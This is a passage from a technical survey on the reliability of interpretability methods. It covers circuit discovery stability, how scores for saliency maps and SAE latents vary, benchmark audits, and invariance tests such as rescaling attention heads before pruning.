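To reduce the noise, Wu and colleagues replace the score in EAP-IG with conductance. As the input moves from the corrupted prompt to the clean one, EAP-IG averages the slope with equal weight at each step and multiplies it by the total change in the edge's activation. Conductance multiplies the slope at each step by the change in the activation during that step:

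$$\text{conductance}(e)=\int \frac{\partial M}{\partial a_e}\cdot da_e .$$

Suppose the input $x$ moves from 0 to 1 and the output is the sum of two branches. The first branch has activation $a=x^2$ and adds $a^2$ to the output, and the second has activation $b=x$ and adds $0.8b$. Resetting $a$ to its starting value lowers the output by 1, and resetting $b$ lowers it by 0.8, so the first branch matters more. EAP-IG ranks them in the wrong order, with scores of 0.67 and 0.8. Conductance ranks them correctly, with scores of 1 and 0.8. Wu and colleagues prove that conductance always ranks branches correctly in sums of this kind, and that EAP-IG does not.

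One study compared conductance with EAP-IG on four GPT-2 and Pythia models. For each template, it drew four samples of 1,000 prompts and measured the overlap between the resulting circuits. The overlap with conductance was at least about as high as with EAP-IG, and often higher, while the circuits were similarly faithful to the model. Conductance reduces the noise from resampling, but it can't make different templates use the same edges.

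### Certified circuits

Anani and colleagues keep the search method but combine its results over many runs. They delete each example from the data set with probability $p$, run the search on what remains, and repeat this 1,000 times. A component enters the certified circuit only if more than a share $c$ of the runs, for example 90%, include it. If the runs disagree too much about a component, the method abstains and leaves it out.

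This gives a guarantee about small changes to the data. Suppose someone adds, removes or replaces $r$ examples. With probability $p^r$, the random deletion removes all the affected examples, and the search sees exactly what it would have seen before. The change can therefore lower a component's share of the runs by at most $1-p^r$. A component that starts above $c$ keeps a majority as long as

$$c-(1-p^r)\ge\tfrac12,\qquad\text{or}\qquad r\le\frac{\log(1.5-c)}{\log p}.$$

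For indirect object identification, Anani and colleagues used $p=0.95$ and $c=0.9$, which cover up to 9 changes to a set of 100 prompts. For photographs, their main setting covers one change to a set of 50. They estimate the shares from a finite number of runs, so the guarantee holds with 99.9% confidence rather than certainty.

The theorem in *Certified Circuits* states that certified components stay certified after such changes, which is slightly more than the proof shows. The proof shows only that a majority of runs still include them. Suppose a search includes an edge unless the data contain one particular odd prompt, and every run on the original data includes the edge. If someone adds nine copies of the odd prompt, the share of runs that include the edge falls to $0.95^9$, or about 63%. This is still a majority, but it is below the 90% needed for certification, so a new certification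 would leave the edge out.

Guarantees that cover more changes require deleting more prompts, which can make the runs unrepresentative. To cover 50 changes on Greater-Than, Anani and colleagues deleted each of 100 prompts with probability 0.99. This leaves one prompt on average, and more than a third of the runs should have none. A vote among such runs is weak evidence of which circuit the search would find from all 100 prompts.

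They also repeated the whole certification 40 times with different seeds for 100 classes of photographs. The circuits had an average overlap of 0.973, and even the least stable classes stayed above 0.95. But the seed only determines which examples each run deletes, and every repetition combines 1,000 runs, so we should expect high agreement. They tested image classifiers and didn't retrain them, so the result doesn't show that language-model circuits are equally stable, or that a retrained model would have the same circuit.

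Certified circuits can be much smaller than ordinary ones. For indirect object identification, they reached 100% accuracy with 13% of the edges, compared with 30% for ordinary EAP-IG. They were also more accurate on photographs. On one collection of difficult photographs, they were right 94% of the time, while the full model was right 7% of the time. These accuracies are harder to interpret, because each test used only photographs of the circuit's own class, so a circuit that always named that class would score 100%.

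Most importantly, certification doesn't test whether the result depends on the substitute value or the search order, or whether other circuits exist. In the OR network, ACDC with zero ablation returns $B$ from any data that include $X=1$ if it always tests $A$ first. Certification would approve $B$ with near-unanimous votes, although $A$ would work equally well.

### Counting every circuit

Méloux and colleagues enumerated the circuits in tiny XOR networks and found many that a search could return. One network with two hidden layers of three neurons had 85 circuits that made no errors. On average, each circuit had 535.8 consistent readings of its neurons as logic gates.

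They also worked in the opposite direction, starting with an algorithm and looking for neurons that behave like its intermediate steps when their values are changed. For just two candidate algorithms, they found 159 placements in the same network that passed this test perfectly. The test is stricter than comparing outputs because it intervenes inside the network, but it didn't identify a single algorithm or location.

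As the hidden layers grew from two to five neurons, the median number of explanations found by starting from circuits rose from 38 to about 910,000, and the median number found by starting from algorithms rose from 8 to about 3,700. No network had exactly one circuit-first explanation, and fewer than 2% had exactly one algorithm-first explanation. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone had 3,209 valid circuits.

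Sampling noise can't explain these results, because the study checked every candidate within its limits. But the study counted circuits by their answers alone, which is a lenient test, as the OR network shows, and many of the circuits may be larger or smaller versions of one another. Training a network on several logic gates at once also reduced the number of explanations, up to four gates. Language models learn many tasks, so they may be less ambiguous than their size suggests, though Chen and colleagues showed that GPT-2 small still allows very different circuits.

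### Redundancy, coarser descriptions and stable effects

One response is that these networks really are redundant. Wang and colleagues, who first mapped the indirect object circuit in GPT-2 small, found backup heads that become important only when someone ablates the main ones. If a network has two copies of a mechanism, a search that returns one copy is incomplete, and a search that returns a different copy each time shows that both exist.

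Chen and colleagues argue that their circuits differ from backups because all of them are active during normal use. Their main test doesn't establish this, because it switches off more than 95% of the edges and shows only that the remaining edges can do the task alone. It doesn't measure how much the full model relies on them.

Circuits with different edges may also implement the same mechanism when described in less detail. Chen and colleagues' two circuits for indirect object identification share 64% of the components that appear in either, but only 4% of the edges. However, each circuit contains around 70% of all components, so two random selections of those sizes would overlap by about 54%. The 64% overlap is therefore weak evidence of a common mechanism. The evidence is somewhat stronger for a task about completing the documentation of Python functions, where the component overlap was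 93% and the circuits had similar numbers of edges in each layer. To show that two circuits share a mechanism, researchers would also have to test what the matching groups of components compute.

The third response is that circuits can have stable effects even if their edges vary. In the Greater-Than results above, two circuits with only three edges in common matched the model about equally often. In their study of small networks, Méloux and colleagues describe a pragmatic view on which stable effects are enough, because an explanation only has to help people predict or control a model. On that view, researchers should report how much both the edges and the effects vary between circuits.

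The prompts used to test a circuit have to include new wording. In one case, Wu and colleagues took a circuit that promotes plural verbs on one prompt and applied it to another, where it made the model more likely to choose a singular verb.

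## How scores that grade explanations change

When two explanations of a model disagree, researchers often score both and keep the one with the better score. But scoring procedures have arbitrary settings too. Changing a setting can change the score of an explanation that has stayed the same, which makes the explanation look unstable. A score can also hide instability if the explanation changes in a part that the score doesn't depend on.

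### Deleting and inserting pixels

The deletion test grades a saliency map by replacing pixels with a fill-in value, starting with those the map ranks highest, and summing the model's output after each step. A lower total is better because it means the output fell faster. The insertion test starts with an image made entirely of the fill-in value and restores the pixels in the same order, so a higher total is better.

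The model $3x_1+x_2$ outputs 7 at the input $(1,4)$. The plain gradient is 3 for $x_1$ and 1 for $x_2$, so it ranks $x_1$ first. Gradient times input gives 3 and 4, so it ranks $x_2$ first. The deletion totals are:

| Fill | $x_1$ first (gradient) | $x_2$ first (gradient times input) |
|---|---|---|
| Replace the value with 0 | 4 + 0 = 4 | 3 + 0 = 3 |
| Lower the value by 0.5 | 5.5 + 5 = 10.5 | 6.5 + 5 = 11.5 |

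Gradient times input wins with the first fill and the plain gradient wins with the second, although neither map has changed.

*Back to the Baseline*, by Picard and colleagues, generalises this example with a proof for linear models. The best order depends on each weight times its pixel value when the fill is zero, and on the weights alone when noise is added. They state that the plain gradient is best when the noise lies between 0 and 1, but such noise brightens the pixels, so reversing the gradient's order gives the lowest total. This error doesn't affect their main conclusion.

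They also tested more than 15 attribution methods on over 2,000 photographs, using ResNet50, a standard image classifier. The fills included noise, single colours, local averages and shuffled pixels. How the methods ranked on deletion depended heavily on the fill, so a researcher could choose a fill that favours a preferred method. Subtracting the deletion total from the insertion total, as Kim and colleagues did to grade their maps, didn't remove this dependence.

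Insertion rankings were much more stable, but this was because the test begins with an image of pure fill, and about 80% of the score came from images unlike anything in the training data. Picard and colleagues conclude that insertion mostly measures how the network handles such images.

Most fills aren't neutral either, since the network confidently predicted a class even for images made entirely of the fill. Realistic fills can put back the information that was removed. If a network recognises a husky by the snow behind it, an image generator asked to fill in the background will paint more snow. Picard and colleagues instead generate an image for each network that brings the activations just before its final layer close to zero. This fill removed more information than existing ones while staying closer to normal images. They still assume that zero activation means no information, and they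 don't show that scores based on this fill rank attribution methods correctly.

### Descriptions written and graded by language models

When one language model (the explainer) describes an SAE's latents, a second one (the scorer) can test each description by using it to make predictions about other texts. van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, examined four scores:

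- Simulation: the scorer predicts how strongly the latent activates, and the score is the correlation with its real activations.
- Detection: the scorer picks out the texts that activate the latent.
- Fuzzing: the scorer judges whether the marked words in a text are the ones that activate the latent.
- Purity: the scorer judges which texts express the described concept, and the score is high if those texts activate the latent most.

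They used SAEs for two language models, Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B, with about 250 latents each. They varied the collection of texts, the random draw of examples from a collection, the explainer (Gemini Flash or GPT-4o-mini) and the wording of the description. For each variation, they computed the intraclass correlation,

$$\mathrm{ICC}=\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{between}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{between}}+\sigma^2_{\text{within}}},$$

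where the first variance is between different latents and the second is between repeated scores of the same latent. An ICC of 1 means that every latent keeps its score. An ICC near 0 means that the differences between latents don't last from one run to the next, and estimates can fall slightly below 0. Van der Ben and colleagues call anything under 0.5 poor. The table gives Pythia first, then Apertus.

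| What varied | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text collection | 0.03 / 0.16 | 0.15 / 0.41 | 0.08 / 0.02 | 0.12 / 0.11 |
| Random draw | −0.02 / −0.05 | 0.18 / 0.07 | 0.35 / 0.16 | −0.01 / −0.08 |
| Explainer | 0.57 / 0.44 | 0.75 / 0.85 | 0.30 / 0.13 | 0.48 / 0.29 |
| Wording | 0.86 / 0.93 | 0.82 / 0.93 | 0.24 / 0.27 | 0.65 / 0.85 |

For every score except fuzzing, the ten best latents in one random draw overlapped with the ten best in another about as much as chance would predict. The draw should matter least, since it only determines which ten of a latent's 100 most activating texts the explainer reads. The descriptions stayed similar between draws, so comparing them would not have revealed the problem. Some disagreement between text collections is legitimate, because a latent for program code may have nothing to detect in Wikipedia, but the scores also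 disagreed between two collections of general web text.

Van der Ben and colleagues then compared these sources of variance with the design of the SAE. For simulation on Pythia, the random draw accounted for 59% of the variance and the design for less than 7%. The design's largest share was 11%, for detection on Apertus, where the text collection accounted for 50%. For every score on both models, the four pipeline choices together accounted for more of the variance than the design did.

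van der Ben and colleagues conclude that differences between SAE designs in separate papers may really be differences between pipelines. The evidence is strongest against using these scores to choose individual latents. Averages are safer, because noise in single latents largely cancels out over hundreds of them. On Pythia, the average detection score stayed between 0.655 and 0.688 across the four text collections. The average simulation score ranged from 0.567 to 0.705, though, which could easily hide a small difference between designs.

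Even a stable average score may be only weakly related to usefulness. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) compared the interpretability scores of 90 SAEs with how well they worked for steering, and found a rank correlation (Kendall's tau) of about 0.30. Ignoring ties, the two rankings put about 65% of pairs of SAEs in the same order, compared with 50% by chance.

### Latents from random networks

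A latent can also have a good description without reflecting anything the model learned. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on random versions of the same models. Some random versions were the models before any training. In others, they replaced the trained weights with random numbers of the same mean and variance, with or without replacing the token embeddings. As a control, they gave the trained model a new random vector as input each time a token appeared.

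In the largest model, the fuzzing scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the control scored close to chance. The score could therefore detect a complete lack of structure but not the effect of training. The smallest models were a partial exception, because their random versions scored lower than the trained ones. Bricken and colleagues had also found a clear difference between trained and random versions of a one-layer transformer.

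A likely reason is that a random network still gives different occurrences of a word similar activations. An SAE can then learn a latent for "the", which is easy to describe correctly. Consistent with this, latents from the random networks tended to activate on only one or a few different tokens at every depth, while latents from the trained models became less tied to single tokens in later layers.

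Heap and colleagues conclude that a high average score is not enough to show that an SAE has found learned features, not that SAEs fail to find them. Their results support this narrower claim, although they tested only the Pythia family and sampled 100 latents per SAE. They recommend routine comparisons with random networks. For GPT-2, Gerasimov and colleagues' comparison across seeds did separate trained networks from random ones.

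### Benchmarks for sparse autoencoders

Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, released a set of eight tests for comparing SAEs, which has become the standard one. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, audited six tests from the current version. One grades automatic descriptions. The others work as follows:

- Sparse probing and sae-probes train classifiers that may use only a few latents. The second uses 113 data sets instead of 5.
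- RAVEL checks whether changing latents can alter one fact about something, such as a city's country, without altering another, such as its language.
- Spurious correlation removal (SCR) ablates latents to stop a classifier from relying on a misleading clue, such as gender when it should predict profession.
- Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) checks whether ablating latents harms the classifier for one class more than those for other classes.

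Chanin first scored one fixed SAE five times with different seeds and calculated how far apart two single scores must be for the difference to be reliable. On another SAE, Chanin shuffled the decoder so that each latent still activated on the same texts but added a different latent's direction to the reconstruction.

| Test | Average score | Smallest reliable difference | Before and after shuffling |
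|---|---|---|---|
| sae-probes, 5 latents | 0.800 | 0.008 | 0.881, 0.881 |
| Sparse probing, 5 latents | 0.852 | 0.012 | 0.858, 0.857 |
| Automatic descriptions | 0.839 | 0.016 | 0.790, 0.790 |
| RAVEL, isolating one fact | 0.706 | 0.004 | 0.697, 0.290 |
| SCR, 10 latents | 0.174 | 0.031 | 0.208, −0.002 |
| TPP, 10 latents | 0.025 | about 0.04 | 0.046, 0.004 |

The first three tests have little noise, but they depend only on when latents activate, so they don't detect even a complete scrambling of the dictionary's directions. For TPP, the smallest reliable difference is larger than the score itself. The low noise for automatic descriptions doesn't contradict van der Ben and colleagues, because this score averages over 1,000 latents.

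To check whether the tests measure quality, Chanin trained 35 SAEs on artificial data with 16,384 known features and compared each test's scores with how closely their dictionaries matched those features. For detecting single features, sparse probing with four latents had a rank correlation of 0.76 with this match. TPP's correlation was −0.03 at its standard setting. SCR's was 0.65 at its standard setting but −0.64 when it ablated 500 latents, so better dictionaries tended to score worse at that setting. Even at the standard setting, SCR ranked a perfect dictionary below 11 of the 35 trained ones.

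The exact correlations are only a rough guide to real models, since SCR's correlation ranged from 0.90 to −0.10 across variants of the artificial data. But SCR and TPP both failed on a real language model too. When 500 latents were ablated, both scores fell as the SAEs trained, which would mean that training made the SAEs worse. Chanin recommends that researchers stop using either metric.

Even with the better tests, it is hard to detect the small differences that researchers usually care about. Chanin trained four variants of a Matryoshka SAE with three seeds each. Only seven of 34 measures distinguished the variants with confidence. Four of those measured reconstruction, and the other three were two versions of sae-probes and the RAVEL score in the table. On several of the remaining measures, a different variant scored best with each seed, so someone who trained each variant once would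 have chosen one mostly by chance.

### Where to measure an ablation

Researchers also grade latents by ablating them and measuring how much the model's next-token probabilities change. A latent is active on many tokens, and they usually measure at the one where it is most active. Noël (2026) points out in *Where You Measure Decides What You Measure* that this token depends on the dictionary.

Suppose a latent is active on two tokens, and ablating it has an effect of 0.1 at the first token and 0.4 at the second with either of two dictionaries. Its activations on these tokens are 5.0 and 4.9 in one dictionary, and 4.9 and 5.0 in the other. The usual method measures the effect at the token with the highest activation, so it reports 0.1 for the first dictionary and 0.4 for the second. The fourfold difference comes entirely from the choice of token.

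For each of two Gemma models, Noël trained six SAEs from the same starting weights, changing one training choice at a time. In the larger model, two SAEs had the same most active token for only 13.9% of latents, compared with 3.5% if tokens were picked at random from those where each latent was active. Agreement fell from 18.1% to 10.0% as the amount of text grew sixteenfold, because more text added candidate tokens. Google's public Gemma Scope SAEs agreed more often, for 30% to 48% of matched latents.

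Noël then measured how much of the variance in ablation effects came from latents seeming to behave differently across dictionaries. Measuring every dictionary at the same tokens lowered this share from 7.6% to about zero in the larger model and from 11.9% to 2.4% in the smaller one. A different rule for choosing the shared tokens gave 6.3% in the smaller model. Most of the apparent disagreement therefore came from measuring the dictionaries at different tokens.

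This doesn't explain the disagreement between SAEs trained from different seeds, because Noël's SAEs all had the same starting weights. The comparison also covers only latents that were active at shared tokens in all six SAEs, which were 55% of those tested in the larger model and 35% in the smaller. The choice of token matters a great deal even within one dictionary. It accounted for 67.4% of the variance, so a single number is a poor summary of a latent's effect.

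Noël checked five papers that ablate single latents and found that none gave a general rule for where they measured. One of them, *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (2026), does describe averaging over all tokens where the latent is active. This avoids relying on one token, but the set of active tokens still depends on the dictionary.

Other settings can even reverse a comparison. Noël asked whether ablating an SAE's most rarely active latents has larger effects than ablating similarly rare latents in a random dictionary. The SAE latents' effects were about 0.68 times as large. Dividing each effect by how much the ablation changed the activation raised this ratio to 1.69.

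The rule for selecting latents also affects scores. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* measured the average effect of ablating each of the 50 highest-ranked latents in several models. It then excluded latents aligned with the model's few extremely large activations and measured again. In GPT-2, excluding 2.3% of latents lowered the average from 0.097 to 0.013. In Gemma-2-9B, excluding 0.7% lowered it only from 0.018 to 0.015.

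## How to test whether a conclusion is invariant

The most direct way to test whether a conclusion depends on an arbitrary choice is to change the choice and repeat the analysis. However, if the change also alters the model, a different result may be correct, and a noisy method may give different results even when nothing has changed.

### The steps of a test

1. State the claim and the decision that depends on it, for example "heads 2, 5 and 9 matter least, so we can remove them".
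2. Choose a transformation that should make no difference if the claim is true.
3. Apply it and check that the model's outputs stay the same.
4. Recompute the report with the same data and settings.
5. Correct for any relabelling that the transformation predicts.
6. Compare the scores, then compare the decisions.
7. Repeat the original analysis without the transformation, using a new seed or sample, to see how much the report varies anyway.

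Passing an invariance test is informative only if the transformation could have changed the report. *Gathered, Not Admitted* (2026) illustrates this with a lens, a tool that turns the activations of a middle layer into scores for the next token. The lens multiplies the activation $h$ by a matrix $J$ that links the middle layer to the last one. Multiplying the residual stream by the same number at every layer would leave $J$ unchanged, so the paper uses a different number at each layer. Both $J$ and $h$ then change, but the lens passes the test because their product changes only by an overall factor, which the final normalisation removes. A learned translator of the form $Wh+b$ would have to be refitted for the rescaled network, because doubling $h$ doubles $Wh$ but does not change $b$.

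How much the output check proves depends on the transformation. If algebra guarantees that the outputs stay the same, the check only catches programming errors. Without such a guarantee, agreement on a thousand prompts is evidence that the two networks compute the same function, but they could still differ on other prompts. Rounding also causes tiny differences in the outputs, so researchers need to set a tolerance before running the check.

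Correcting for relabelling prevents false alarms. For example, if neuron 3 becomes neuron 7, an equivariant report will refer to neuron 7 instead of neuron 3, and that doesn't count as a change.

The rerun shows whether a difference is larger than ordinary noise. In Karasan's rotation study, for example, this control ruled out noise as the reason decisions changed.

It is best to settle all of this before looking at any results. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026), a paper on circuits, warns that researchers who are free to choose their analysis can also make an explanation look stable. They could do so by reporting only the transformations it survived.

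### Rescaling an attention head

Bum Jun Kim's *Same Function, Different Gradients* applies this kind of test to gradients with respect to a model's weights. Developers often treat a large gradient as a sign of importance, so they may shrink a model by pruning the attention heads with the smallest gradients.

An attention head has query weights $W_Q$ and key weights $W_K$, and it compares positions using only the product $W_QW_K^\top$. If we multiply the query weights by $c$ and divide the key weights by $c$, the product stays the same:

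$$(cW_Q)(c^{-1}W_K)^\top=W_QW_K^\top.$$

If an attention head's query weights and biases are multiplied by $c > 1$ and its key weights and biases are divided by $c$, the head attends to the same tokens and produces the same output, but its gradients change. A step of a given size is a smaller fraction of the larger query weights and has less effect, so their gradient shrinks by a factor of $c$. The gradient of the key weights grows by the same factor.

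Suppose both gradients have length 1 and we score the head by their combined length. After rescaling, the score is

$$S(c)=\sqrt{c^2+c^{-2}}.$$

This is 1.41 at $c=1$ and 3.02 at $c=3$. A second head with a score of 2 ranks above the first before the rescaling and below it afterwards, although neither head's behavior has changed.

If the key and query gradients have lengths $k$ and $q$, the score can take any value from $\sqrt{2kq}$ upwards. Kim uses this to prove that rescaling can produce any ranking of the heads, as long as each head can be rescaled independently and no gradient is zero. For example, if the lowest possible scores of three heads are 1, 2 and 3, all three can reach 4, 5 and 6, so we can assign those scores in any order.

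Kim carried out this construction on DistilBERT, a small language model, and exactly reversed the ranking of the 12 heads in one layer. The largest change in any output score was below 0.00001, and no prediction changed.

### From scores to pruned models

The theorem shows that a ranking can change, but not how often it changes under less carefully chosen rescalings. Kim therefore ran 66 audits on models trained for standard language tasks, each covering one layer. In the median audit, only one of the three highest-ranked heads was still in the top three after rescaling. Picking three of a layer's 12 heads at random, twice, would give the same median overlap.

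The average gradient also became about 2 to 3.5 times as large, which matters for any procedure with a fixed threshold. Private training, for example, limits how much a model can learn from any one person's data by shrinking each gradient that exceeds a threshold. In the median audit, about 21% of examples moved across that threshold.

Kim used the same examples before and after each rescaling, so sampling noise can't explain the differences. A useful control would keep the weights fixed and compare the rankings from two different samples of examples. If those rankings also had little in common, the scores would be unreliable even without rescaling.

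Comparing the decisions based on each ranking shows the practical effect of a change in ranking. In the most extreme case, Kim pruned 22 heads from both the original and a rescaled version of ELECTRA, a language model trained here to judge whether film reviews are positive. The two versions made the same predictions before pruning, and 18 of the 22 heads removed were the same. But after pruning, accuracy was 50.92% for the original, close to guessing, and 94.84% for the rescaled version. Pruning removed every head in the original's last layer but left two in the rescaled version's.

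The original weights gave the worse result here, so we can't assume that gradients are more trustworthy in the coordinates a model was trained in. This was the largest gap among 14 such comparisons, and it came from a strong rescaling, with factors between 0.125 and 10.

Milder rescalings, by factors between 0.5 and 2, had mixed effects. The table shows results for RoBERTa, another language model. The overlap is the Jaccard overlap between the heads removed from the two versions, and the gap is the difference in their accuracy after pruning, in percentage points.

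| Task | Overlap, lowest 15% removed | Gap | Overlap, highest 15% removed | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of film reviews | 0.833 | 0.46 | 0.375 | 0.57 |
| Does a sentence answer a question? | 0.760 | 0.40 | 0.419 | 18.47 |
| Are two sentences paraphrases? | 0.630 | 17.89 | 0.333 | 7.35 |

For film reviews, the highest-ranked heads were quite different in the two versions, yet removing them left both versions with nearly the same accuracy. That might not matter to someone who only needs a smaller model, but it would be a problem for someone reporting which heads are important, because the report would depend on an arbitrary scale.

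The experiments don't show that the imbalances already present in ordinary models are enough to change a decision. Kim argues that they are enough if even the mild rescaling changes one, but the mild rescaling's factors for two heads can differ fourfold. Equalising the sizes of the paired weights in the public models Kim examined would take factors between 0.837 and 1.077, a ratio of at most about 1.3. A stronger reason for concern is that some compression methods rescale or rotate weights before another tool prunes the model. The second tool's choices can then depend on a step that was only meant to save memory.

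### Scoring the invariance of an explanation

Kim's test changes the weights and keeps the input. For transformations of the input that leave the prediction unchanged, Crabbé and van der Schaar turn the definitions of invariance and equivariance into scores. If $G$ is the set of transformations, $|G|$ is their number and $s$ measures how similar two explanations are, the scores for an explanation $e$ at an input $x$ are

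$$\mathrm{Inv}(e,x)=\frac{1}{|G|}\sum_{g\in G}s\big(e(gx),\,e(x)\big),\qquad \mathrm{Equiv}(e,x)=\frac{1}{|G|}\sum_{g\in G}s\big(e(gx),\,g\,e(x)\big).$$

A perfect score is 1. For explanations made of real numbers, $s$ is the cosine similarity.

For example, the output of $f(x_1,x_2)=x_1x_2$ stays the same if we swap the two inputs, so the attributions should swap too. With integrated gradients and the baseline $(1,0)$, the input $(2,3)$ gets the scores $(1.5,4.5)$. The swapped input $(3,2)$ should therefore get $(4.5,1.5)$, but it gets $(2,4)$. The cosine similarity between the expected and actual scores is 0.71. $G$ also contains the identity, which always scores 1, so the equivariance score is the average of 1 and 0.71, or 0.85. With the baseline $(0,0)$, both inputs get $(3,3)$ and the equivariance score is 1.

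Swapping the inputs leaves a baseline of $(0,0)$ unchanged but turns a baseline of $(1,0)$ into $(0,1)$. Crabbé and van der Schaar prove that integrated gradients is equivariant if the transformations only reorder the features and leave the baseline unchanged. The same holds for methods that replace one feature at a time with its baseline value.

They then measured the scores on networks for heart traces, molecules, three-dimensional shapes, text and images. When there were too many transformations to test them all, as with the possible reorderings of the 1,000 points in a shape, they averaged over 50 random ones.

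Gradient SHAP often scored below 1. Some of that shortfall could be sampling noise, because the method uses random baselines and can give two different maps for the same input. Rerunning it on the untransformed input would show how much of the shortfall is noise.

Methods that identify influential training examples using the model's loss were always invariant, because the loss depends on the input only through the prediction. Methods that identify them by comparing activations were invariant only in layers whose activations did not change under the transformation.

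The scores are harder to interpret when a model is only approximately invariant. Crabbé and van der Schaar trained a network on randomly shifted images and heart traces, which made its predictions almost independent of position, but its saliency maps were still far from equivariant. This can happen because a small ripple in the output can have a steep slope. Adding $0.001\sin(1000x)$ to a function changes its value by at most 0.001 but can change its slope by up to 1. A low score here may reflect the model's real slopes rather than a fault in the method.

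Cosine similarity also ignores the overall scale of an explanation, so a map whose values all double after a transformation can still score 1. This is acceptable if people only look at which areas stand out, but not if they read the values.

### Checking that the report changes with the model

Invariance alone is not enough, because an explanation that never changes is perfectly invariant. A program that gives every pixel a score of 1 for every image and model is perfectly equivariant under shifts. A less obvious case is an edge detector, which outlines the objects in a picture without using a model. If the picture shifts, the outlines shift with it.

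In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether saliency maps change when the model does. They replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output back, and compared the maps at each stage. In a second test, they shuffled the training labels and trained a new network until it had memorised them. Its maps should differ from those of a network trained on the correct labels, because the shuffled labels are unrelated to the images' content.

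Plain gradients passed both tests. Guided backpropagation, which sets negative values to zero as it sends gradients back through the network, failed. Its maps stayed almost the same when the weights were random, so they could not reveal faults in what the network had learned. Yet it had passed Kindermans and colleagues' pixel-shift test, so using only one of these tests would have given an incomplete picture.

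For integrated gradients, the result depends on how one compares the maps. After Adebayo and colleagues randomised many layers of a photograph classifier, people could still recognise a bird in the map. The rank correlation with the original map stayed high for absolute scores but fell to about zero for signed scores. Much of this happens because integrated gradients multiplies by the input. In an image of a white digit on black, with a black baseline, every background pixel scores zero whatever the weights are, so even a random network produces a map in the shape of the digit.

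*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) argues that the verdicts of these checks also depend on the images. If a picture contains only one object, a good map for a trained network and a meaningless map for a random one may both highlight it. The paper therefore uses images with more than one object, such as a digit and a shape, with one network trained to name the digit and another to name the shape. Guided backpropagation passed this version of the test because its maps highlighted the object that determined each network's answer and looked different from those of a random network.

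This weakens the case against guided backpropagation, though it doesn't overturn the original result for ordinary photographs. It also suggests a better test than replacing every weight with a random number, which is so drastic that even a poor method's map could change. We can instead change the task in a known way and check whether the map changes in the right direction. Heap and colleagues' comparison of trained and random transformers is a similar randomization test for descriptions of SAE latents, and it could be refined in the same way.

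### Comparing the remedies

If a conclusion fails a test, the best repair is usually to measure something that the transformation cannot change. For attention heads, Kim suggests removing each head in turn and measuring how much the model's outputs change, which takes an extra run of the model for every head. Multiplying the length of each set of weights by the length of its gradient takes less computation. If the query weights have length 2 and their gradient has length 1, the product is 2. After rescaling by $c=3$, the lengths are 6 and ⅓, and the product is still 2.

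Each score gave the same top three heads before and after rescaling in all 66 audits. The algebra guarantees this, apart from rounding, so this result confirms that the code works but doesn't show that either score finds the heads that matter.

A score can be invariant under one transformation but not another. Low-rank adapters (LoRA), a popular way to fine-tune a model with less compute and memory, add the product $BA$ of two thin matrices to an existing weight matrix. Replacing $B$ with $BG$ and $A$ with $G^{-1}A$ leaves the product unchanged for any invertible matrix $G$, including one that mixes the columns of $B$. One importance score that takes little compute stays the same only if $G$ rescales the columns without mixing them. Kim derives another score that is invariant under every $G$, but it applies to the product as a whole. It can't show which column of $B$ is most important, because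 the columns depend on $G$.

Another remedy is to adopt a fixed convention. We can rescale every head so that its query and key weights have equal length before computing the gradients. In the example above, weights of lengths 6 and ⅔ both return to length 2. Every rescaled copy of a model then gives the same ranking, and existing software still works. In all 14 comparisons that involved pruning whole models, the two versions lost the same heads, though Kim acknowledges that these could be the wrong heads.

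Different conventions can also produce different rankings. Suppose two heads have balanced weights. The first has gradients of lengths 1 and 4, and the second has two gradients of length 2.5. Their combined scores are 4.12 and 3.54, so the first head ranks higher. Another reasonable convention is to rescale each head until its combined score is as low as possible. The scores are then 2.83 and 3.54, so the second head ranks higher. Both rankings are invariant under rescaling, so we can't use invariance to choose between them.

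Researchers can also build a constraint into the network. *Symmetry Reveals Layerwise Dynamics* (2026) studies transformers that learn to classify from examples in their input. Such a network could carry out a simple algorithm while rotating its coordinates from one layer to the next, which would make the algorithm hard to recognise. To prevent this, the paper applies a random transformation at each layer. The transformation is redrawn every time the network runs, because later weights could undo a fixed one. The resulting explanation describes the constrained network, and applying it to an ordinary one requires evidence that both work in the same way.

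Averaging over the choices is attractive when there are finitely many and no reason to prefer one, as with the feature orders in a Shapley value. Crabbé and van der Schaar prove that averaging an explanation over all the transformations of an input makes it invariant:

$$e_{\text{inv}}(x)=\frac{1}{|G|}\sum_{g\in G}e(gx).$$

For a detector that decides whether a concept is present, the average is the share of transformed copies in which it finds the concept. A value of 0.5 could mean that the detector changes its answer whenever the image moves, which is useful to know but doesn't describe any single image. They recommend averaging only when no method that is invariant by design is available.

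An average also needs weights. Equal weights are natural for 187 shifts of a heart trace, but the scaling factor $c$ can be any positive number, and no probability distribution treats all positive numbers equally. Averaging over $c$ therefore replaces an arbitrary choice of scale with an arbitrary choice of range, which changes the result. The head's average score is 2.48 over $c=\tfrac13$, 1 and 3, but 7.14 over $c=\tfrac1{10}$, 1 and 10.

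If several choices are defensible and none is clearly right, researchers can report how much the results vary across those choices. Sarpong and Commey argue that asking which of two attributions is correct usually amounts to asking which mathematical requirements one prefers. If so, reporting one number hides a real disagreement. *Explanation Multiplicity* varies seven defensible choices in the search for a circuit and measures how often this changes the resulting claims, including a statement written for a regulator.

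The range still depends on which choices count as defensible, and it is not very informative when the choices have no limit. The attention head's score can range from 1.41 to infinity, and reporting that range would only show that the score is useless. Reporting a range suits choices that change the question, such as the baseline of an attribution or the substitute value in an ablation. An invariant quantity is better for choices that only change how the same network is written.

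### Matching the invariance to the claim

Choosing the transformation in step 2 is the hardest part of the test, because people disagree about which changes should not matter. In *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017), Sundararajan, Taly and Yan take a strict view. They require every attribution method to be implementation invariant, meaning that it gives the same attributions for any two networks that compute the same function. They argue that several sets of weights may compute the same function and training can end at any of them depending on where it starts, so a difference in attribution between them would reflect an accident of training.

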